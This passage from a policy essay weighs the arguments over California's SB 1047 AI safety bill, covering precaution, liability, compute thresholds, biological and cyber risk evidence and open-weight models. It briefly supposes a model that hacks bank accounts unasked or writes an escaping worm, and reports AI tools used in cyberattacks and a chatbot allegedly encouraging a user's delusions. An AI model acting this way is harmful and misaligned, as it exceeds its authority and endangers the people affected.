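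SB 1047 never contained Hawaii's standard. Dean Ball had made a similar claim in February, writing in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the bill would apply the precautionary principle to all AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a developer who could not show in advance that a model was safe could train it and certify it afterward. Ball's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* quoted the section listing what such a developer had to do before training, including protecting the model against theft and building in a way to shut it down. Each was right about part of the bill, which imposed duties before training but did not make proof of safety a condition of training.

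The final version of SB 1047 was even further from Thierer's definition. It required developers to take reasonable care, but they didn't need an agency's approval to release a model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the level of confidence in a model's safety among the provisions that opponents had misdescribed. The bill was precautionary in Sunstein's broad sense, since it imposed duties before the harm had occurred, but "guilty until proven innocent" describes the Hawaii bill much better.

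### The argument for waiting

Put together from Thierer, Reason and Will Rinehart, the general argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules written early in a technology's life are usually wrong.
2. Wrong rules persist.
3. Most of the harms that people fear from a new technology never arrive.
4. Targeted law can deal with those that do.
5. Lawmakers should therefore wait.

The first premise has good support. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball gave the example of AI systems that learn on the job. Developers might do this by giving a model a very long working memory, which would change little for regulators, or by letting it rewrite its own weights, which would create a different set of risks. He did not want a law to assume either method. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that if California had passed such a bill two or three years earlier with a threshold of 10^23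 operations, it would probably have stopped Meta from releasing Llama 2, an open model that safety researchers went on to use in dozens of papers.

Early rules do the most damage when they prescribe a method. SB 1047 would mostly have let companies write their own protocols and held them accountable for whether the protocols were reasonable. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, pointed out that broad standards have an advantage over detailed rules when nobody yet knows the best precautions. A reader of Aaronson's blog described a drawback of such standards. The bill told courts to compare a company's protocol with those of similar developers, so the safest legal strategy would be to copy everyone else, and every company would then share any flaw in the common approach. The bill reduced this problem somewhat by also telling courts to consider how rigorously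 a company had investigated the risks itself.

To support the second premise, Thierer's essay cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent only once. These figures do not show how many of the rules needed updating. Specific examples are more persuasive. Another Astral Codex Ten commenter noted that the threshold for reporting large financial transactions has been $10,000 since 1970, and would be about $80,000 if it had kept up with inflation. The final text of SB 1047 avoided this problem by adjusting its $100 million cost threshold for inflation every year.

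But columnists who worry that bad laws will outlive their purpose have the most reason to worry about laws written in an emergency. Legislators who wait for a disaster will write their law in the weeks after it, when the public is frightened and nobody wants to be seen arguing for restraint.

Thierer's book defends the third premise with a history of "technopanics", such as the alarm over online predators in the 2000s. Most of his examples concern media, privacy and social habits, so they are a reasonable guide to fears about chatbots and homework. They are less useful for judging fears about pathogens, which are better compared with fears about other technologies that can kill many people at once. Feared harms also sometimes don't occur because someone took a precaution. Astral Codex Ten's readers discussed "Cockcroft's follies", the filters that John Cockcroft insisted on fitting to the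 chimneys of Britain's Windscale nuclear plant. His colleagues thought they were a waste of money until a reactor caught fire and the filters held back part of the radioactive release.

Targeted law, the remedy in the fourth premise, already exists in many forms. Reason relied on product liability. *The Lurking Dangers in State-Level AI Regulation* (Rinehart, 2024) added the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers and the recall of unsafe vehicles. These remedies work well when harms are frequent and moderate, because victims can sue, regulators can see a pattern, and the company survives to pay and improve, but they work badly for a single loss too large for any defendant to cover. Ball himself mocked the idea that punishing the culprit would be enough. "The terrorist is liable for the pandemic, and I look forward to suing them," he told 80,000 Hours, adding that AI companies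 still had a responsibility to reduce well-known dangers.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow for catastrophes. The premises describe what usually happens, and nearly all the expected loss from catastrophes comes from the exceptions. Fire insurance is not a mistake just because most homeowners never have a fire.

### Ball's version

In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written in the summer of 2024, Ball made a better argument that does not depend on the fears being false. He thought it wiser to wait until someone had shown more clearly that AI models could cause a catastrophe, and said he would not necessarily be shocked if that happened soon. Lawmakers could then write a bill based on evidence and aimed at the most likely risks. The evidence would probably push Washington to act, and Ball considered the federal government better suited to the task than California.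 He also feared the precedent, because he expected many promising technologies in the coming decade and did not want legislatures to regulate each of them based on speculation.

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that by then it would be too late. Ball answered that this would be true only if three things all happened:

- models jumped from causing little harm to causing catastrophic harm, without a stage in between;
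- those models were uncontrolled, because a developer released the weights, a company guarded its closed model badly, open developers quickly matched a dangerous closed model and released theirs anyway, or a malicious group built its own;
- policymakers stayed indifferent while this went on, for perhaps 6 to 18 months.

He found the first the most believable because the damage from a cyberattack depends as much on the target as on the attacker's skill, so a modest improvement in a model could lead to a large loss. He thought the second unlikely, since companies such as Meta had investors and reputations to protect. He rejected the third outright. The federal government had taken control of much of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and he wrote that it could use the Defense Production Act to seize an entire AI laboratory.

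The third condition is too strict a test for Ball's opponents to meet, because governments that are not indifferent may still be divided or slow, or respond with a bad law. SB 1047 took nearly seven months to pass even with large majorities, and its audits would have started only in 2026. Salib, a law professor who described himself as skeptical of AI regulation in general, doubted that a better law was coming. The Trump administration was openly hostile to AI safety rules, and he wrote that four years was about as long as language models had taken to go from curiosities to elite programmers. In his view, rejecting a decent state bill in favor of a federal one made sense only if Congress was likely to offer one.

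### When the evidence comes with the disaster

Waiting does little harm when mistakes can be corrected. Rinehart discussed the economics of this in June 2024. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if a step cannot be undone and people expect to learn more later, holding back has extra value because it preserves the choice. Rinehart cited later work by the economists Dixit and Pindyck for the caveat that putting off a decision also has disadvantages, and argued that advocates of precaution tend to leave out the losses from delayed innovation.

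Both sides can use this reasoning, depending on what they think is irreversible. Nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model once people have downloaded them, or bring back the dead. Ball worried that laws are also hard to reverse. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said in 2025, meaning that an early choice limits later ones. He has a point, but a legislature can repeal a law. LawAI, a research institute, has more recently proposed a middle way between precaution and waiting, using the phrase "radical optionality" for policies meant to keep options open while AI's course is uncertain.

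Thierer's request for actual evidence of harm raises another difficulty. For biased software or faulty cars, it means acting after the first cases, but the first case of an engineered pandemic would already be a disaster. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the International AI Safety Report on this dilemma: early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities leap suddenly.

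Ball's standard avoids most of this problem, because tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability before anyone uses it, but somebody has to run the tests and publish the results. In his rebuttal to Mowshowitz, Ball said he had written in favor of reporting requirements for frontier models. SB 1047 would have required testing, detailed records and reports of safety incidents, so its defeat also removed a source of the evidence he wanted to wait for.

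Aaronson's best-known reply, that the same reasoning "could be deployed against any AI regulation whatsoever", addressed the fear that SB 1047 was a stalking horse and that one mild law would lead to many harsh ones, not the argument about timing. Salib similarly charged that criticisms by Ball and others of vague terms and limited enforcement budgets "tip easily into fully general objections" that would apply to any law. The timing argument is less open to this charge, because Ball said what would change his mind and then did change it. Within about a month of SB 1047's last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Ball later told 80,000 Hours that it was one of the reasons he came to support SB 53.

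Aaronson answered the advice not to rush. In the comments under his post, he wrote that Wiener had consulted everyone concerned and revised the bill extensively, that nothing better was likely to emerge, and that legislators could always pass an improved version later. He added that anyone who found the idea of serious harm from current AI ridiculous should not mind a liability law, since it would cost companies very little unless the harm occurred. This understated the bill's cost, because companies would also have paid for protocols, tests and audits in years when nothing went wrong.

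### A break-even calculation

Whether a rule to prevent a catastrophe is worth its cost depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose the rule costs *C* dollars a year, the catastrophe would cost *H* dollars, its chance in any year is *p*, and the rule reduces that chance by a fraction *r*. The rule prevents an average of *r* × *p* × *H* dollars in losses each year, so it pays for itself if *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *H*).

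If a rule costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm by a tenth, it breaks even when the chance without the rule is 2 percent a year ($20 million divided by $1 billion, a tenth of the harm). The table adds a larger harm and a case in which lost innovation raises the cost of the rule to $2 billion a year.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Break-even chance, $10 billion harm | Break-even chance, $1 trillion harm |
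|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2% a year | 0.02% a year |
| $2 billion | Never pays | 2% a year |

In the lower left cell, the rule would lose money even if the disaster were certain, because a tenth of $10 billion is $1 billion. In the upper right cell, someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand a year should still support the rule. People who agree about the probability of a catastrophe can therefore disagree about the bill. The columnists generally assumed a high cost because they counted the products and companies that would never exist. Supporters assumed a low cost because the large laboratories already did much of what the bill required, and many supporters had a far larger harm in mind. Ball called the combination of events he described unlikely, but in three of the four cells an unlikely event can be enough to justify the rule.

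The size of the harm is not obvious. At SB 1047's minimum of $500 million, the cheap rule breaks even only if the chance of harm is 40 percent a year. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that several past hacks had already cost more than that, and another replied that an AI capable of one such attack could be asked "to do a second one". Twenty attacks at $500 million each would cost $10 billion.

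The rule's effectiveness matters just as much. Ball doubted that hostile governments or Hamas would care about a lawsuit from California's attorney general. If the rule removes only 1% of the risk instead of 10%, every break-even figure in the table rises tenfold.

The same method applies to Ball's advice to wait. If the $1 trillion harm has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each year, the $20 million rule yields a net benefit of $80 million a year. A better law that cost the same and was twice as effective would yield $180 million a year. Over ten years, the early rule alone yields $800 million, waiting two years for the better law yields $1.44 billion, and passing the early rule and replacing it after two years yields $1.6 billion. Waiting is better only if the early rule would block the better law and the better law would arrive within about five and a half years.

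The probabilities of severe AI harms do not have to be pure guesswork. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks.

### Evidence on biological weapons

Ball asked for a clearer demonstration that models could contribute to a catastrophe. The evidence on biology since 2024 is mixed. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, quotes the experts who advised California on frontier AI. They wrote that evidence that models contribute to weapons risks from novices had grown even since their draft report of March 2025. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the report's three lead authors.

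The companies changed their own classifications as a precaution in the same year. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons. In July OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "High" biological risk under its safety framework, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice to cause severe harm.

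Uplift studies measure how much better people do with AI than without it. In one trial, described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent. The groups were small, and the participants only wrote plans.

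In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, against 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a margin of error wide enough to include no benefit.

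These results fit Ball's 2024 view that biological risk was "at least a bit overrated" because of the equipment and physical steps involved, but that AI could still give a motivated group meaningful help. However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. It also tested novices, so it provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training.

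### Evidence on cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organizations and succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The model also made mistakes, such as returning passwords that did not work.

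A larger change came in the spring of 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker must break into and move through step by step. Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reproduces Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's end-to-end ranges, including one that no model had solved before. A simulated network is easier to attack than one with alert defenders, but this was the kind of evidence Ball had asked for, because a government laboratory had demonstrated the capability before anyone caused a disaster with it.

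By late 2026 officials were describing real AI-assisted attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in them since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Newsweek reported on December 5 that the FBI had warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world.

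The warnings show that attacks have become more frequent, faster and cheaper, but not that any single attack has become catastrophic. The British agency said that the methods were not new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This supports the argument in the AEI commentary published after the veto that strong AI models were the best way to improve defenses, and that slowing their development would therefore harm safety too.

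### Would the Binance theft have counted?

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's own investigation, as Futurism described it, found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The loss was more than twelve times the $500 million minimum for critical harm under SB 1047, but the bill's definition had several other requirements.

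The clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons does not apply. The clause on cyberattacks covered only critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, health or safety in California. That definition includes a power grid but probably not a cryptocurrency exchange, particularly if the exchange keeps operating after the theft. The model would also have had to carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it, and the public accounts do not show that it did either.

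The clause on models acting with limited human oversight is a closer fit. It included loss of property, and theft is a crime of intent. Whether it applied would depend on how independently the hijacked tool acted. If the hackers directed it step by step, a court could find that it had more than limited human oversight, even though the hackers provided it. The last clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity, but only to public safety and security, and a private company's financial loss is hard to fit under that heading, however large.

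Every clause also required that the AI be a covered model or a derivative of one, and that it cause the harm or materially enable it. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) quoted the security executive Ori Segal, who said the tool was one of Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the hackers might have found another way in. The theft would most likely not have been a critical harm, although better information about the tool could change that assessment.

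No publicly known event has clearly met the definition. No one is known to have used AI to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or to kill large numbers of people by attacking infrastructure. Ball's 2025 remark that SB 1047 would not have prevented any catastrophe so far still appears correct. But such a short period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about how likely one is. If the chance were 2 percent a year, two years would pass without one 96 percent of the time.

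### What followed the evidence

Ball's condition has been met for cyberattacks, where models have demonstrated the ability he wanted to see before lawmakers acted, but only partly for biological weapons. Half of his prediction about what would come next also came true, in that the federal government reacted quickly. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes an executive order of June 2, 2026, on screening selected models for up to 30 days before release, from an administration that had until then firmly opposed such measures. Ten days later, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was a foreign national, so it suspended access for everyone.

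The carefully designed law did not follow. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that the government had no specific authority to block a release and no fixed thresholds for doing so, and quoted Ball calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He had also warned, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, that any overreaction to Mythos would probably take the form of state control. For a free-market writer, officials who can hold back a product without a statute are surely worse than a published duty of reasonable care. Waiting did not prevent the intervention, though SB 1047 might not have prevented it either, since a state law does not bind Washington.

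In early December 2026, two years and two months after Newsom's veto, Congress had several frontier AI bills before it but had passed none.

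## Whether to regulate models or their uses

A law on AI can place duties on the people who build models or on the people who use them. Utah requires generative AI systems to disclose to consumers that they are synthetic, and Colorado requires the developers and deployers of high-risk systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that SB 1047 differed from such laws because it focused mainly on the development of the models themselves. Many free-market writers thought model development was the wrong target, regardless of when legislators acted.

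The columnists argued that a general-purpose model is a tool with countless uses, nearly all of them good, and that its size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In their view, the wrongdoer is the person who uses a model to do harm, and that person is already subject to criminal law, consumer protection law and tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. They concluded that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses rather than the development of models.

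*California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called it a "faulty premise" that size or power makes a model inherently dangerous. It recommended that lawmakers focus on how people use a model and reduce specific risks, giving privacy violations as its example. That is a reasonable example of regulating a use, but SB 1047 was about weapons and infrastructure, and the commentary did not explain what a use-based rule for those would contain.

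The day after the veto, R Street wrote that a core tenet of technology policy is that regulation should address "real-world outputs and system performance" and not hold back underlying capabilities. It said federal agencies already oversee algorithms in aircraft, medicine and cars, and trial lawyers are ready to sue if something goes wrong.

But free-market writers did not agree on what regulating uses should mean. Dean Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that regulating uses leads to "regulatory neuroticism", because officials tend to define "high-stakes" uses so broadly that they include almost everything valuable. California already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. R Street had similar worries about the cost of Colorado's law. These writers mostly wanted governments to enforce existing laws, so their argument depends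 on whether those laws are enough.

### Motors, computers and bazookas

The best-known comparison, between AI models and electric motors, came from Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and AI entrepreneur rather than a free-market columnist. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), he wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. In an earlier letter to his readers, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he predicted that motor makers liable for every harmful use would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, published in From the New World, quoted that passage to argue against the bill.

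Ball preferred to compare AI models to computers. In February 2024 he asked whether Apple could guarantee that a MacBook it had not yet built would never cause substantial harm. In his August post on Hyperdimensional, he imagined a 1984 bill "just like SB 1047" that made computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm done with their machines. But by August SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, and a developer that had done so would not have been liable even if a criminal had used its model to cause a disaster.

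The comparisons also assume that a frontier model is about as dangerous as a motor. A commenter under *On the Proposed California SB 1047* replied that the law bans the sale of bazookas because of what buyers might do with them, so somebody has to find out whether a given model is more like a chainsaw or a bazooka. Adam Thierer also accepted restrictions on bazookas. Regulators do oversee some motors directly. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft engines separately from the aircraft.

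Ball acknowledged in the same August post that the comparison might not hold: "Maybe AI is nothing like the computer as a technology." He allowed that if models became dangerous enough, something like SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with them, but he did not think they had. The comparison with tools therefore cannot show that the risk is low, and it is persuasive only to someone who already thinks so.

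### What a negligence claim requires

Negligence is the part of tort law that deals with carelessness. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains what a victim would have to prove, each point to a likelihood above 50 percent:

- Duty: the developer owed the victim a duty of care. Courts usually recognize a general duty not to create unreasonable risks, but they hesitate to make anyone responsible for a third party's crime unless, for example, the defendant actively increased the danger.
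- Breach: the developer did not take reasonable care. Following industry practice is not a complete defense, because a whole industry can be careless.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened without the carelessness, and it was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of it.
- Damage: the victim suffered an actual injury, usually to body or property. Courts often reject claims for lost profits alone.

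Ramakrishnan concluded in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence was the only tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers. Ball similarly wrote in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability always exists in the background and that no law protects software from it. A columnist who recommends relying on existing law therefore accepts that developers may sometimes have to pay for what their users do.

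### What SB 1047 would have added

The bill kept the negligence standard of reasonable care but let the state enforce it, even before anyone was hurt. Under the final text from the California Legislature, the attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a court to order the developer to comply. Only the large penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat, and that harm did not have to reach $500 million.

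Victims could not have sued under the bill, but they would have kept their existing rights, including the right to sue for negligence. The bill might have made those cases easier to win. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The test records the bill required could have served as evidence, and developers would have had to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it. They could not have used contracts to shift their liability under the bill to customers.

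Ball feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability", meaning developers would pay for harm however careful they had been. He pointed out that a good safety plan was only one of several factors a court would consider. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, writing in Lawfare in May 2024 about an earlier version of the bill, objected that developers would be liable only if they failed to take the precautions it listed. He wanted true strict liability. The final text supports Weil's reading, though after a disaster a jury might well take a harsh view of what counted as reasonable.

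### An attack on a power grid

Fortune (2024) described the bill as an attempt to stop people from manipulating AI systems to wipe out the state's electric grid, among other things. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, skips the tests for hacking ability that its competitors run, and releases it. A criminal uses the model to get precise instructions for breaking into a utility's control systems. The resulting blackout kills several people and causes $2 billion of damage.

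Under existing law, prosecutors can charge the criminal if they can find and arrest him, but he will not have $2 billion to compensate the victims. The victims can sue the developer, and would argue that releasing an untested model increased the danger and that the competitors' tests show what reasonable care required. The developer would answer that the criminal could have used another model, or that the utility had poorly protected its systems. It would also argue that the crime was an intervening cause, which breaks the legal link between any carelessness on its part and the blackout.

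Van der Merwe and his co-authors write that courts increasingly accept this last defense only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and that the industry's own warnings make that hard to claim. But some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and courts could treat AI developers the same way. Liability might also leave some victims uncompensated. After a blackout, families of the dead could recover damages, but a business that only had to close until the power came back might get nothing, and blackouts cause a lot of that kind of loss.

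Under SB 1047, the developer would already have broken the law when it released the model without assessing it. An auditor or an employee might have noticed, and the attorney general could have gone to court before the attack. Afterward, the attorney general would still have had to prove that the violation caused the harm. The penalty for a first violation could not exceed $20 million, or 1 percent of the damage, and would go into a state law enforcement fund. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

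Small changes to the facts would change the outcome:

| Change to the facts | Victims' negligence suit | Attorney general's case under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested carefully and used strong safeguards | Probably fails, because there was no breach | No violation |
| An ordinary person could have found the instructions elsewhere | Weak, because the attack might have happened anyway | Not a critical harm |
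| The developer skipped the tests, but no attack has happened | No claim without an injury | Could seek a court order, and a penalty if the threat was imminent |
| The criminal uses the model to plan a bombing of substations | Much the same | Not a cyberattack, so it would have to qualify as another harm of "comparable severity" |
| The model cost $80 million to train | Much the same | Not a covered model |

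The bill would have made the most difference where a developer had skipped its tests and nobody had yet been hurt. Choi notes that a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a traffic ticket but cannot be sued for negligence. California had no comparable penalty for an AI developer whose carelessness had not yet hurt anyone.

### The case for duties on developers

The Los Angeles Times printed two opinion pieces side by side, one for the bill and one against it (Last and Lekas, 2024). Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, responded to the argument for regulating uses rather than models. He wrote that cyberattacks and the use of bioweapons are already illegal, but that the law lacks a way to prevent the harm.

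Lawsuits deter companies less as the possible harm gets larger, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss to the public is $100 million, but the expected loss to the company is at most $5 million. A company that considers only its own losses would not spend $10 million on a precaution that would remove the risk. SB 1047's penalties were too small to correct this, so the bill relied on requiring developers to test their models and install safeguards.

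Some harms involve no criminal user. In one scenario from Van der Merwe and his co-authors, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. In another, a customer tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts without being asked to. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds the theft of a model from its developer. A rule about uses would do little to prevent a laboratory accident or make a company protect its model from theft. This is the most serious gap in the columnists' argument, because SB 1047 explicitly covered these cases.

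Developers are also in the best position to test, since they have the model before anyone else and can change it. Ramakrishnan warns that liability alone gives them a reason not to test too thoroughly, because whatever they find may become evidence against them. He calls after-the-fact liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse." SB 1047 would have required testing, although the records would still have been useful to anyone suing the company.

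Supporters also compared AI with other industries. Bengio wrote that society does not let drug, aerospace or food companies judge their own work. In *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, Marcus replied to Ng and other opponents that people take lawsuits by an attorney general for granted in nearly every other industry, from cars to medicine. Several of the critics' examples support this reply. R Street praised the Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. Paul Lekas, who represents a software trade association, compared SB 1047 to halting production of a prescription medicine because someone had overdosed on it. But medicines must go through years of trials before sale, far more than SB 1047 required of AI developers.

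The critics answer that a drug has a stated purpose, so a trial can measure whether it is safe for that purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to test. The history of steam power partly supports both sides. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) compares SB 1047 with the regulation of hazardous industries during the industrial revolution. Boilers were a general-purpose technology, and in 1852 Congress required tests of the boilers themselves, but only for steamboats and only after many deadly explosions.

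### Causation and foreseeability

Lekas argued that SB 1047 would force developers to anticipate every possible misuse of their models, which is impossible, especially without accepted standards for measuring the risk. In February, Ball gave the example of a hacker with poor English who tells a model that he is the IT director of a wastewater plant and needs all employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polished email, and the hacker adds a malicious link. GPT-4 wrote the email when Ball tried this. Nothing in the request revealed what the email was really for, and the damage would depend largely on the plant's security.

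The example shows that no developer can guarantee safety, but reasonable care does not require a guarantee. A court would be unlikely to blame a developer for failing to block an email that looks like thousands of innocent ones. But a developer can be liable without having foreseen the details of a crime. As Choi explains, it is enough that the general nature of the harm was foreseeable, and courts have sometimes treated hijacking by outsiders as foreseeable. A developer has a better defense if someone else retrained the model and substantially changed its behavior, which matters most for open-weight models.

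Causation is the harder problem. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, writes that legal scholars have largely avoided it because it is so hard to decide whether an AI system caused a given accident. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, doubts that victims could easily prove causation, foreseeability or a clear standard of care. He thinks New York's bill would not solve the problem, since judges with little technical training would have to interpret words like "reasonable" and "appropriate". He warns of a "liability lottery".

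If Frazier is right that the tort system struggles to connect a developer to a disaster, it is a weak replacement for safety rules, and R Street cannot rely so heavily on trial lawyers. Frazier wanted liability to work alongside technical standards, audits and safety research, preferably at the federal level, and did not claim that existing law was enough. Salib replied that New York's bill and SB 1047 let companies choose their precautions and capped the penalties at a level unlikely to ruin them.

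Since then, victims have begun to sue AI companies under existing law. Ramakrishnan lists a series of these suits, many of them over suicides. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss one against Character.AI, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones. Another suit, filed against OpenAI in December 2025, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a man who then killed his mother. These cases support the columnists' claim that tort law can address harm from AI without a new statute. They also apply that law to the developer, after people have died, and none involves a loss too large for the company to pay.

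### The compute threshold

Heritage and R Street both called SB 1047's threshold arbitrary. The bill counted the total operations used in training, but Heritage misdescribed the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a measure of speed.

Compute is a rough proxy for danger because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. But training data and methods matter too. Ball pointed out in February that new open models were matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with a small fraction of its parameters. A small model trained specifically on biology could be more useful to a terrorist than a large chatbot, and the bill would not have covered it, as Newsom complained in his veto message.

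The February version of SB 1047 covered models above a compute threshold and also any model with similar performance, however little compute it had used. Ball objected that this would bring in startups and that key terms were undefined, and Heritage called the performance standard "nebulous". After lawmakers removed that standard, Heritage criticized the remaining compute threshold for treating size as danger. A compute threshold is clearer than one based on capability but less accurate.

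The bill covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both a computing threshold and a $100 million cost threshold, so falling computing prices would have moved models out of the bill's scope. R Street Institute predicted instead that more and more small companies would cross the threshold as computing became cheaper. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made the same prediction and added that better algorithms would require a lower threshold to keep the risk constant. They would have been right if the bill had counted only computing operations, and the concern was fair for fine-tuned models until August, when lawmakers added a cost threshold for them.

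Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If the price halves, a company can use 2×10^26 operations and still be exempt. If better methods also double what each operation achieves, the exempt model could be as capable as one that would once have needed 4×10^26. The state agency could not change the dollar limit, so unless the legislature amended the bill, it was more likely over time to miss dangerous models than to burden small companies.

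Supporters accepted a rough measure because the alternative was to regulate far more developers, including small businesses and academics, which Brookings noted the bill left alone. Last added that startups build products on the large models, so testing those models once reduces the risk for everyone downstream. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* opposed the bill but granted that, at first glance, it covered only models larger than any then deployed and only the most severe harms.

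A developer whose safe model met the threshold had to pay for unnecessary tests and paperwork but could still release the model. Dangerous models below the threshold were subject only to existing law, as the columnists wanted all models to be.

California's next bill, SB 53, added a revenue threshold. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue would face lighter requirements than larger ones, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Cheaper computing does not move a large company below a revenue threshold, but a small company with a dangerous model still gets the lighter requirements.

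## Effects on open-source development

Duties on developers are hardest to apply to open-weight models, wherever lawmakers set the threshold. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a safeguard or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own hardware, where the company can do none of these things. It also cannot take the weights back, because it does not know who has them.

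The safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. Dean Ball, who defended open models throughout the debate, acknowledged in his August 2024 post on Hyperdimensional that anyone could currently subvert an open model's safety protections.

Open weights have large benefits as well. Academics can study such models directly, and startups that cannot afford to train their own can build on them. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported in July 2024 that critics thought SB 1047 might discourage companies like Meta from releasing weights, which would hit startups especially hard. The free-market version of the argument runs as follows:

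1. SB 1047 made developers answer for derivatives of their models.
2. Once the weights are public, a developer can neither foresee nor control what other people make from them.
3. A company will not publish weights if it may have to pay for harm it can neither foresee nor control.
4. Developers would therefore keep their best models closed, and everyone who builds on open models would lose.

### Reason's August 2024 column

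Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* argued at length in August 2024 that SB 1047 could derail open-source innovation. The column describes the bill as it stood after the July 3 amendments. According to the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), lawmakers next amended the text on August 19, so some of what the column says was out of date within days or weeks.

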